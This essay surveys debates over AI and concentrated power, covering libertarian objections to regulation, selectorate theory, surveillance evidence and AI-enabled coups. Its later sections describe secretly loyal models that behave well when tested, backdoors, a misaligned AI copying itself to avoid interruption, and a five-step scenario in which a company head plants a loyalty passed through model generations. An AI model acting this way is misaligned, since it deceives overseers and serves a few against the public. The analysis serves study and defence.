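# AI, Concentrated Power and the Libertarian Case Against Central Control

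## What are the two fears, and who holds them?

People arguing over who should control artificial intelligence (AI) raise two fears. One is that a small group, in a company or a government, will use AI to rule without the soldiers, officials, workers and voters whom rulers have always depended on. The other is that laws meant to make AI safe will put control of it in few hands and so create a tyranny of their own. Libertarians, who want a small state with narrow powers, mostly warn about the state. Many believe that the freedom to own computers, run AI models and share information protects people better than a regulator would.

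Both fears arise over whether a government should be able to halt a large training run. Training is the stage in which a company feeds huge amounts of data through a model, on thousands of chips, until the model acquires its abilities. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said governments should have this power. Stanton reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that, under Amodei's proposal, government agencies or testers they license would examine the most capable models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, and for the danger that humans lose control of them. The government could then block a model's release or its training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory because one careless company can endanger everyone, however careful the others are.

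People who worry about engineered plagues think this brake should already exist. A writer at Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, argues similarly for licensing training runs above a set amount of computing power, and notes how little current law can do. California's AI safety statute, SB 53, sets its threshold at 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, but it only requires companies to report what they are doing about such risks and gives nobody the power to order a halt.

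Libertarians objected the same day. In Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026), Tosin Akintola pointed out that the Trump administration had targeted Amodei's own company only months before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had set out the objection more fully in March, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. Patel argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so loose that officials can make them mean whatever they like. They could call a model manipulative for saying the president's tariffs are a mistake, or a security threat for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

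Patel cites the Department of War's response after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department threatened the company with two laws that have nothing to do with AI. Congress wrote one in 2018 to keep parts from the Chinese firm Huawei out of military hardware, and the other in 1950 to keep steel mills running during the Korean War. If officials can misuse those laws, Patel would rather not give them one written for AI.

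Amodei's proposal includes a partial answer, a defined administrative procedure that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That would stop an official from blocking a model on a whim. It would do less against an agency that follows every step but stretches the meaning of "unacceptable", unless judges were willing to overrule the agency on national security. So the disagreement over this power is partly about AI and partly about how much trust courts and legislatures deserve.

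### The terms of the dispute

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Frontier developers get it from specialised data-centre chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000 according to the blogger Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Compute matters politically because it is physical and scarce. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that AI research's dependence on one very specific supply chain gives governments leverage over it that they would otherwise lack.

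A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a frontier model in the first half of 2026, and Amodei wrote in June that it had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. A hospital could download one from a Chinese laboratory and run it on its own machines, and the laboratory could not switch it off. Matthew Petti defends open-weight models in Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026), against what the magazine describes as a coalition of foreign policy hawks and safety activists.

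Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a terrorist asks a model for help making a virus. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend, as when a model copies itself to another server so that nobody can interrupt its task. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that neither requires a hostile machine, and that a misused system may be working exactly as its makers intended. Solving one problem can therefore leave the other unsolved or make it worse. An AI that does exactly what its owner says is a success for alignment, but Patel observes that a despot would want an army of such AIs.

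Power concentration means a small group gaining large and unchecked power over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of an invented company named Apex AI. The company's systems advise a government council, draft its proposals and filter what its members read. In the end, the executives could seize control outright but have no need to.

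In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way despite resistance. They call a concentration of power "extreme" only when AI enables a few actors to acquire power, those actors use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

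Lock-in means that a political order becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it. 80,000 Hours suggests that a government run by AI systems might permanently enforce a dictator's values, even after the dictator dies.

### Tyranny and centralisation

People on every side of this dispute switch between "tyranny" and "centralisation" as if they meant the same thing. Tyranny is rule by people who answer to nobody, while centralisation means only that few people or firms make the decisions. A society can have either one without the other.

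The AI chip industry is highly centralised. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI compute capacity. Yet TSMC does not rule anyone. It has to please its customers, and its government can tax it and take it to court. The danger of such concentration lies in what it makes possible. Patel reports the common worry that with only three leading AI companies, a government that wants to pressure the industry knows exactly which companies to target.

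Tyranny without centralisation is less familiar, but history has many examples. In the American South before the Civil War, hundreds of thousands of slaveholders each had almost unchecked power over the people they enslaved, and no single ruler directed them. Spreading AI widely does not rule out tyranny either, because a state could use widely available models to watch everybody. Patel estimates that a government could use a cheap open model to process a frame from every one of America's 100 million surveillance cameras, every ten seconds, for about $30 billion a year, and expects the price to fall tenfold annually. If the three leading companies all refused to help, the government could run an open model that was a year or so behind theirs.

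80,000 Hours allows that the few people in power might turn out to be kind, and it does not count rule by a benevolent dictator as tyranny "in the most egregious sense". It would still be tyranny in the plainer sense of unchecked rule, and the organisation thinks much would be lost. Most people would have no say, fewer ways of life would shape the future, and the ruler's moral blind spots could become permanent. The organisation asks readers to imagine that the Romans or the Victorians had made theirs permanent.

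### Four positions

80,000 Hours represents those who expect AI to concentrate power unless somebody governs it. It worries most that a leader with a large AI workforce would no longer need to persuade people to help run an economy or carry out a coup. It wants auditors to check models for secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group), and companies to disclose what their systems can do and share the best ones widely where that is safe. It acknowledges that government oversight that makes a power grab harder for a company may make one easier for officials. Partly for this reason, it advises most people, for now, to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

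A second group considers that difficulty the central problem, because they see governing AI as the main route to tyranny. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation.

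Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about powers the state already has. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono argues that there are few clear limits on how the state may punish AI companies, and that this endangers constitutionally protected speech. The investor Peter Thiel extends this worry to world government. Nora Belrose did the same in *AI pause will likely backfire*, arguing that the global enforcement needed for a pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny to an unacceptable level.

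Others share the distrust of central control but think that limiting the state is not enough, because someone must still defend against plagues and hackers. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, predicted that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power, and called for openness instead, so that society could defend itself. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to speed up protective technologies that do not centralise power, an approach he calls d/acc, or defensive accelerationism. Patel is sympathetic to this hope but doubts that it will work, because AI gives everyone more leverage on the assets they already have, and the government starts with a monopoly on violence.

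The last group would accept some central control to avoid something worse. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland argues that nobody is a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI, so safety requires many years of slowdown. He adds that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown has to be international. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to reach a deal with China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training but leave today's safe applications alone.

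| Position | Holder | Fears most | Asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will concentrate power unless it is governed | 80,000 Hours | A few people in command of AI workforces that replace everyone else | Audits for secret loyalties, disclosure, wide access to the best models where safe |
| Governing AI is itself the main route to tyranny | Adam Thierer, R Street Institute | State control of AI and computing | No ban on superintelligence; for Londono, clear limits on the state's power to punish AI firms |
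| Spread power and build defences | Howard; Vitalik Buterin | Safety rules that leave AI in few hands | Openness and protective technology |
| Accept some central control to avoid a worse catastrophe | Lifland, AI Futures Project | Superintelligent AI that nobody can align | A pause, then a slowdown agreed with China |

The rows overlap more than the table shows. Amodei wants the state to be able to block training, which puts him near the bottom row. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland's group worries about dictatorship too. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ends in either an AI takeover or a global human dictatorship, and Alexander says the group designed its current proposal, Plan A, to avoid both.

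Plan A would let the American and Chinese governments halt AI chips remotely and would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030. It would also require companies to publish their research, so that rivals with the same compute could catch up. Alexander, who defends the plan, admits that a less idealistic government might enact the parts that concentrate power without those that spread it.

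### How dangerous AI is, and who should control it

People who think AI is dangerous disagree about whether the state should be in charge of it. Patel describes the building of superintelligence as "a terrifying, unprecedented thing", which Lifland would hardly dispute, but the two have different opinions of governments. Lifland concludes that governments must stop it for a while. Patel concludes that nobody is qualified to oversee it, including the Pentagon and the White House, and wants the law to ban particular destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, and restrict what the government itself may do with AI.

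People who hold either fear can appeal to the idea of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers. Belrose counts permanent global tyranny as an existential risk and uses it to argue against a pause. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise distinguish humanity's permanent disempowerment from extinction, since people might survive disempowerment and even prosper. Anyone who accepts this has to weigh a rogue AI against a permanent dictator, because showing that one of them is terrible doesn't settle the matter.

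People can also want regulation for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that letting a few unrestrained companies race for market share and investors' money would lead to the worst outcomes, which would be a reason for rules even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. But Karpf does not want Amodei to write those rules, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. When Amodei first called for a power to block dangerous AI, in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Economists call this regulatory capture, and people who are not libertarians can fear it too.

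Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, finds the scale from "more government control" to "less" absurdly crude. He argues that the important questions are how a government gets involved, on what terms, and what it is trying to achieve, and that supporters of regulation constantly disagree with each other about them.

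## Why might AI make rulers less dependent on the people they rule?

Even a dictator depends on other people. Soldiers guard the borders, police arrest opponents, officials run the ministries, and workers pay the taxes that fund them all. People who fear AI-enabled tyranny think that this dependence has often protected ordinary people better than constitutions have, and that AI could end it.

Rulers need other people's work, and people can refuse to do it, do it badly, or do it for a rival. So rulers avoid giving orders that too many people would refuse, and they offer pay, public services and political rights in return for cooperation. If AI systems could do the work, rulers could give those orders anyway and would have less reason to offer these benefits.

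Soldiers and police have helped to bring down governments by refusing to attack protesters. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government, which had sent thousands of armed police, soldiers and militiamen into the city. Local commanders let the march pass, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. With an automated force, the government would have needed far fewer people willing to attack the crowd.

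*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why even a brutal government has to be careful with its security forces. If it antagonises them, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Civilians have a quieter form of the same power, because the state relies on most people to pay their taxes and obey the law without being forced, and no state has enough police to coerce everybody all the time.

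AI could weaken these people's position without replacing all of them. A police officer who knows that a machine could soon do the job has little leverage to refuse an order, much like a striking worker whose employer has replacements ready.

### How many supporters does a ruler need?

Selectorate theory, which four American political scientists developed around 2000, makes this argument more exact. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) assumes that leaders mainly want to stay in office. The winning coalition is the group whose support a leader needs to do so, and the selectorate is everyone who has some chance of joining that group. Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 was at most the 43% of voters who chose him. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but Hussein's coalition consisted of the Republican Guard and his own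 clan.

A leader can reward supporters with private goods that only they enjoy, such as business privileges, protection from the law or permission to take bribes. The leader can also provide public goods that benefit everyone, such as education, public health and the rule of law. Private goods are an efficient way to satisfy a small coalition of supporters. In a large coalition, each person's share becomes so small that spending on public goods wins more support. On this theory, democratic leaders provide more public goods because they need millions of supporters, whether or not they are better people.

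Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on the loyalty of the 100,000 soldiers, police officers and officials he needs. He can pay each of them $10,000. If AI-run machines replace 90,000 of them, he can pay the remaining 10,000 people $100,000 each from the same budget.

Deserting the ruler also becomes a worse bet when the ruler needs fewer supporters. Suppose a million people are qualified to serve, and a rival who took power would have the same budget and choose supporters from the million at random. If a ruler needs 100,000 people, a deserter has a one-in-ten chance of a place under the rival, and so gives up $10,000 a year for an expected $1,000. If a ruler needs only 10,000, the chance falls to one in a hundred, and the deserter gives up $100,000 a year for the same expected $1,000.

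Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the result a norm of loyalty, and expect it to be strongest where the coalition is small and the selectorate is large. They think leaders who could design their own institutions would choose this arrangement, with rigged elections in which everyone may vote. The Soviet Union came close to it. Almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, so the leadership could always replace anyone disloyal.

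The theory is hard to prove. At the extremes of democracy and autocracy, the researchers' index of coalition size has a correlation of 0.9995 with their measure of democracy, so it is very hard to tell whether coalition size matters or something else about democracies does, such as a free press. In between, the correlation is 0.63. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) criticised the statistics in the fuller version of the theory, which the same four political scientists published in 2003. They argue that the method suffers from omitted variable bias, meaning that it may credit coalition size with the effects of a factor left out of the calculation. The theory therefore gives good reason to think that a smaller coalition is cheaper to buy, but it is a weaker basis for estimating how much worse government would become.

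### States that live on AI profits

Rulers need money as well as supporters, and most governments get it largely by taxing what people earn and spend. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, built a model in which the money a ruler has left to use freely is:

R + N × r × φ(g) − p × g − W × z

N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and φ(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the amount of public goods, g. The ruler pays a price p for each unit of public goods and gives a private reward z to each of the W members of the winning coalition. R is income the ruler receives whether or not citizens cooperate, such as oil revenue or foreign aid.

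Some public goods, such as free speech and freedom of assembly, make people more productive, which brings in taxes, but also help them organise a revolt. A ruler who lives on oil loses much less money by closing newspapers than one who lives on taxes. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this and found that governments with plenty of oil or aid money responded to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods, and their chances of becoming more authoritarian rose. Governments without such money provided more public goods and democratised.

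They were writing about oil and aid, but profits from AI systems that need few human workers would belong in R too. AI could then help a ruler by both raising R and lowering W. Neither change would force a government to become repressive, but income of this kind makes repression easier for a government already tempted by it. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, though it had established parties and independent courts before the oil arrived.

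Kulveit and colleagues think democracies could lose their reason to listen to citizens, even if nobody plans it. A ministry might replace its clerks because AI is cheaper, and an army might automate because a rival has. Members of parliament might begin to ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Each decision might look sensible by itself, and crime and petty corruption might even fall.

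Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI does most of the work, that share will shrink, and governments will come to rely on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. In the past, states that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Elections could continue after states stopped needing their citizens in these ways, but governments would lose less by ignoring voters.

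Paying everyone a basic income would solve poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues think it could make the political problem worse. Citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them, so a government could threaten people's livelihoods and they could not make a similar threat in return.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful resistance. Jedlička points out that people also act on what they expect to happen. Customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who expect AI to make them powerless might likewise start a major political conflict long before AI can take away their power.

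Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and organise. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so each institution people might use to resist would already be under pressure. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely. But resistance would have to come early, because a general strike, which can paralyse a country where people do the work, would achieve little once machines do it.

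### What surveillance has done so far

Some of the best evidence on AI and repression predates chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied the facial-recognition systems that Chinese local governments bought, using data that end in 2020. They compared 9,267 protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports with nearly three million government contracts. In 28,023 of these contracts, police forces and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

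Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much something usually varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as fast economic growth, might have caused both, so the researchers repeated the calculation using only the unrest they could predict from local weather. A thunderstorm affects whether people protest but is unlikely to change police budgets by itself. This calculation gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

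Measuring whether the technology worked was harder, because the places with the most of it had bought it in response to unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much weather that favored protest raised unrest in different places. The effect was a quarter smaller where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where they had bought cameras along with it. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI that hospitals, schools and banks had bought, which suggests that the ability to identify people made the difference.

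The evidence for the reduction of a quarter is fairly weak. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the result for AI and cameras together is stronger. Local governments also chose how much AI to buy, so places with a lot of it may have differed in other ways. The result held when the researchers checked for several such differences, including past unrest and police hiring.

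The finding most relevant to the dependence argument is that a year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology replaced some police, but the departments were still far from operating without people. Beraja and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

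They also found that companies that won a security contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new software was for ordinary commercial customers. A government that buys AI to control its people can therefore end up with a stronger AI industry, which it can buy from again.

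Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and roughly 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or one full-time employee for every 180 people. At that ratio the United States would need about 1.9 million secret police. At $100,000 each in pay and overheads, they would cost $190 billion a year. Patel estimated that having AI watch the country's surveillance cameras would cost $30 billion a year.

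The two sums pay for different things. Stasi officers opened letters, recruited people's neighbours and interrogated suspects. Software that watches cameras does none of this, and somebody still has to make the arrests. But the Stasi's size was also a weakness, because the government had to pay, vet and monitor every employee.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, June 2026) compares six such AI systems from six countries with different kinds of government. It traces each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, drawing on sources such as audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and journalists' investigations.

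| System | Where | Purpose | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Tracing cars by their licence plates | Officers give vague reasons for searches, so audits are ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Police have wide discretion, and there is only a patchwork of recommendations to limit them |
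| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | It was more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants wrongly, and the city scrapped it |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommending military targets | It had a 10% error margin, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on a check |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Identifying supposed security threats | Simple rules decide whom the police detain |
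| Sfera | Moscow metro | Taking fares by face recognition | By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests |

Sania and colleagues identified six features that help such systems serve authoritarian ends:

- too much reliance on automation
- the merging of large amounts of data in one place
- the use of administrative and military systems for purposes of control
- gaps in oversight and regulation
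- users who ignore the rules
- harm to protected groups

They had expected the features to differ considerably between democracies and autocracies, but found that they did not. None of the features depends on especially advanced or accurate AI.

Six cases cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers chose systems with enough public documentation in English, and they left the study of features that might prevent abuse to later work. So they have not shown that a system is as dangerous in Amsterdam as in Xinjiang, and the SlimmeCheck case suggests that it is not. Amsterdam officials tested SlimmeCheck, found that it did worse than the existing method, and dropped it. In Moscow, by contrast, the law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services.

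Lavender is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on people to say no. The Israeli military said that analysts checked whether each target met the requirements of international law. According to the investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts under pressure to meet performance standards checked only whether the target was a man. If so, the analysts kept their jobs and their formal power to reject targets, but seldom used that power. A government could therefore keep all its human staff and still lose the restraint they provide.

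### What would rulers still depend on?

Rulers also need people to tell them the truth, and frightened people often don't. In what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma, the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about what they think. In 1958 and 1959, Chinese officials who were afraid of seeming disloyal reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The government took grain from villages based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved. An AI model trained on the same reports would also have overestimated the food supply.

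A government can learn from protests that something is wrong. Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese censors have generally allowed news of local unrest, and that some scholars think such news helps the central government discover what local officials are hiding. If facial recognition prevents protests from starting, the central government loses some of that information.

Cameras avoid part of the problem because they record where people go, regardless of what those people would tell an official. They are much less useful for finding out what people believe. Sania and colleagues report that the authorities in Xinjiang have treated emotions, changes of expression and even skin pores as signs of criminality. Police who rely on such signs will detain harmless people and miss some real opponents.

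Bad information would make an AI-supported dictatorship poorer and more cruel, but it might not end the dictatorship any sooner. A ruler needs good information to manage an economy but much less to scare people away from a demonstration, because arresting the wrong people can also frighten them. Mao Zedong's government believed false harvest reports, yet he remained in power until his death in 1976.

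Citizens would have AI as well. Beraja and colleagues cite research from many countries in which social media helped protest movements, and AI could help people translate leaked documents or plan a campaign. AI might be most useful to people inside the government. A soldier who refuses an order alone risks prison or execution, but a whole regiment that refuses is hard to punish, so anything that helps soldiers discover that they agree makes refusal safer. The same technology also helps a ruler find the doubters before they find each other. The state would also start with more data and the power to arrest people for using the wrong software.

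*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents have none of the human motives, such as fear of punishment, that a regime uses to control its servants, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense. AI would also leave the regime with more citizens angry about losing their jobs.

The point about loyalty is serious, but it offers little comfort. If a dictator's AI systems stopped obeying, a misaligned AI could end up in command of an army. If they did obey, the unemployed would face a ruler who no longer needed their work or taxes. The regime would be most vulnerable to their anger halfway through the change, when it had dismissed many of its soldiers and officials but still needed the rest.

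A ruler would also depend on the people who build, repair and instruct the AI. Selectorate theory suggests that this dependence could be strong. If a regime needed 500 specialists and only 1,000 people in the country had the skills, a specialist who deserted would have an even chance of a place under the next ruler. Such a regime would be more like a military junta than like the Soviet Union, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect loyalty in juntas to be weak. The specialists might even take power themselves. If AI systems learned to do the specialists' work too, the ruler could do without most of the specialists.

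As long as the specialists were necessary, they could restrain the ruler, but mainly for their own benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write that when Richard I of England died in 1199, 197 barons and the pope had the power to choose the next king. The new king, John, depended on the barons, and in 1215 they forced him to accept limits on his power in Magna Carta. Most English people were then unfree peasants, and they got very little from it.

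## How could a small group use AI to seize a country?

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, often one inside the army or the government. The plotters seldom command most of the soldiers, so they have to convince everyone else that they have already won. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson explains why, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight their comrades or end up on the losing side, so each officer tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the old government has fallen. Some summon the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government,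 because the officers who prefer it do not know how many others agree with them. Coups can fail when people stop believing that the plotters have won. In Turkey in July 2016, plotters forced a state television presenter to read their statement, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on another channel by video call and asked people to go into the streets. Soldiers could see that the government was still fighting, and the coup collapsed by the next day.

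Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI that is superhuman at things like strategy, hacking and designing weapons could let a few people, or even one person, seize power. They point out that the fear of a rogue AI has almost the same structure. In both cases a superhuman AI seizes power, but in a coup it does so for the few people who control it. They name three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help with a coup.

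### The three risk factors

An AI workforce could openly obey one person. AI systems would first need to do the work of soldiers, police officers or officials with little human help, and somebody would need to set them up to put that person's orders above the law. Davidson told AXRP that under current law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow the head of state's instructions.

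A workforce like this would never refuse an order. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution, and Davidson stresses that they also expect one another to keep it, so a president who wanted a coup would get little help from them. AI might also give dictators generals who are both competent and obedient. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, points out that the generals who win wars are also the ones best placed to overthrow the ruler, so dictators have tended to appoint loyal mediocrities and have governed badly as a result. His title suggests he doubts that AI would solve this problem.

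Loyalty of this kind is fairly easy to find, because nobody has hidden it inside the model. An inspector could read the system's instructions, or give it a simulated order to arrest members of parliament and see what it does. Getting permission to inspect would be harder, since armies keep such details secret. A leader could also change the instructions after the inspectors leave, so inspectors would need to check every later update.

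A secretly loyal AI would appear to serve its institution while working for somebody else. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes this from a basic backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would need no such trigger, but it would have to understand its situation, recognise opportunities to help its master, and behave well whenever somebody might be testing it. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time were not intelligent or independent enough for this but that later ones soon might be, and models have improved a good deal since.

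Secret loyalties would make it much less useful to inspect AI systems before using them. A parliament could require the army's AI to obey the constitution, and the army could test it, but the AI could still be secretly loyal to someone else. Secret loyalties would also make a large conspiracy much easier to keep quiet. If a plot needs 1,000 human infiltrators and each has a 1% chance of talking, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. If the plotters used 1,000 copies of one AI model instead, their main risk would be somebody discovering the secret loyalty in that model. Investigators might find an unapproved change in the training records or suspicious material in the training data, or a test might reveal the loyalty.

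A few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. To seize a country with it, they would need it to outmatch whole institutions at skills such as hacking or political strategy, and they would need to be able to use it unobserved. A president's opponents can normally hire lawyers and strategists about as good as the president's own, but they could not hire an AI that only the president had. The public would also get fewer warnings, because an AI asked to design an illegal weapon may not alert a journalist the way a human engineer might.

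A private company has already held a mild form of this power. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public, largely because it was so good at hacking. The company gave it to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their software first. This was a sensible precaution, and Anthropic announced it openly, but it also let one company decide who could use the model to defend themselves. If a company's leaders wanted to abuse such a position, the signs might include large computing jobs that no team could explain or an executive using the best model without leaving a record, but outsiders probably wouldn't see either.

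Exclusive access would also make secret loyalties harder to find. If one company had much better AI than everyone else, government inspectors would have to examine its models with the help of weaker ones.

### Routes to power

The most direct route is to turn a country's own military AI against its government. A head of state could give the order if the systems put his commands first. A company executive might have built a secret loyalty into them, or hackers might take control of them. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, observes that no single illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's armed forces, because officers and soldiers use their own judgement in a few extreme circumstances. If machines replaced these people, control could rest on a single point of failure at the top.

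Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that plotters would need only 10% of the machines if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for anyone who designs such systems, because doing nothing looks like the cautious choice.

Plotters could also use AI to design and build weapons of their own. This would be harder to hide than a secret loyalty, because a drone factory needs land, parts and electricity that somebody has to supply.

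In a conventional coup with AI help, people would still seize key buildings. AI could help them judge which commanders would resist, disrupt the government's communications, or spread word that the old government had already fallen. If Singh is right about how coups succeed, that last use could matter most.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) is more cautious about what control of computers can achieve. Most of the paper analyses a hypothetical system in which five AI agents run a government's computing. No single agent can undo a lawful order to stop a program, but several together can. Sahoo and Shenk refuse to draw political conclusions from this. "Political power is not stored in a data centre," they write, and they describe two steps that depend on people between controlling computers and controlling a country. Officials, commanders and companies have to decide to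 comply, and somebody has to win the contest over who rules and bring the armed forces into line.

Sahoo and Shenk apply research on real coups to show what control of information can do. In Ghana, officers acted on their expectations about who would win, so a computer system that made a disputed situation look settled could influence them. In Turkey, the president still had channels for contesting the plotters' claim to have won. The generals who took over Myanmar in 2021 used control of communications to consolidate their power, but they had seized it through an ordinary human chain of command. Sahoo and Shenk use these cases to work out what a serious model of an AI-enabled coup would have to include, not as evidence about whether such a coup would work.

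The two gates help protect today's countries, where people staff the ministries and the armed forces. They would offer less protection once a loyal AI workforce had replaced many of those people.

Elected leaders can also dismantle the checks on their own power. Hugo Chávez, a Venezuelan army officer, led a coup in 1992 that failed and put him in prison. He then won the 1998 presidential election, and over the next few years he replaced the constitution and filled the supreme court with his supporters. Davidson calls Venezuela the best case study of a healthy democracy becoming an authoritarian state in this way.

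AI could give such a leader better political advice than his opponents have. It could also replace officials who would otherwise stall or demand a respectable justification. Sahoo and Shenk think this kind of consolidation is probably more plausible than a coup. It is also hard to resist, because there may be no single moment when the whole country can see what is happening. People have to decide whether a new judge or a postponed election is serious enough to fight over.

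### A scenario, and where it could fail

Davidson and colleagues describe a plot that the chief executive of an AI company could carry out almost alone. It would have roughly five steps, and someone could stop it at each one.

1. The company replaces its researchers with AI systems that obey the chief executive. Employees and directors can see this happening and can insist that the systems put the company's rules first. This may be the best chance to stop the plot, because nobody has to detect anything hidden.
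2. The chief executive tells these systems to make the next model secretly loyal. No other person has to know. An engineer could still find out if the company keeps full training records that the chief executive cannot delete.
3. The new model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on. Each generation gives auditors another chance to find it. But if they use the company's own AI to help them, they may be relying on an accomplice.
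4. The armed forces buy systems based on these models. They could refuse to depend on one supplier, or keep people in charge of most units.
5. The systems seize key sites and block anyone who might intervene. Human soldiers and civilians can still resist, especially if they learn quickly that most of the country opposes the coup.

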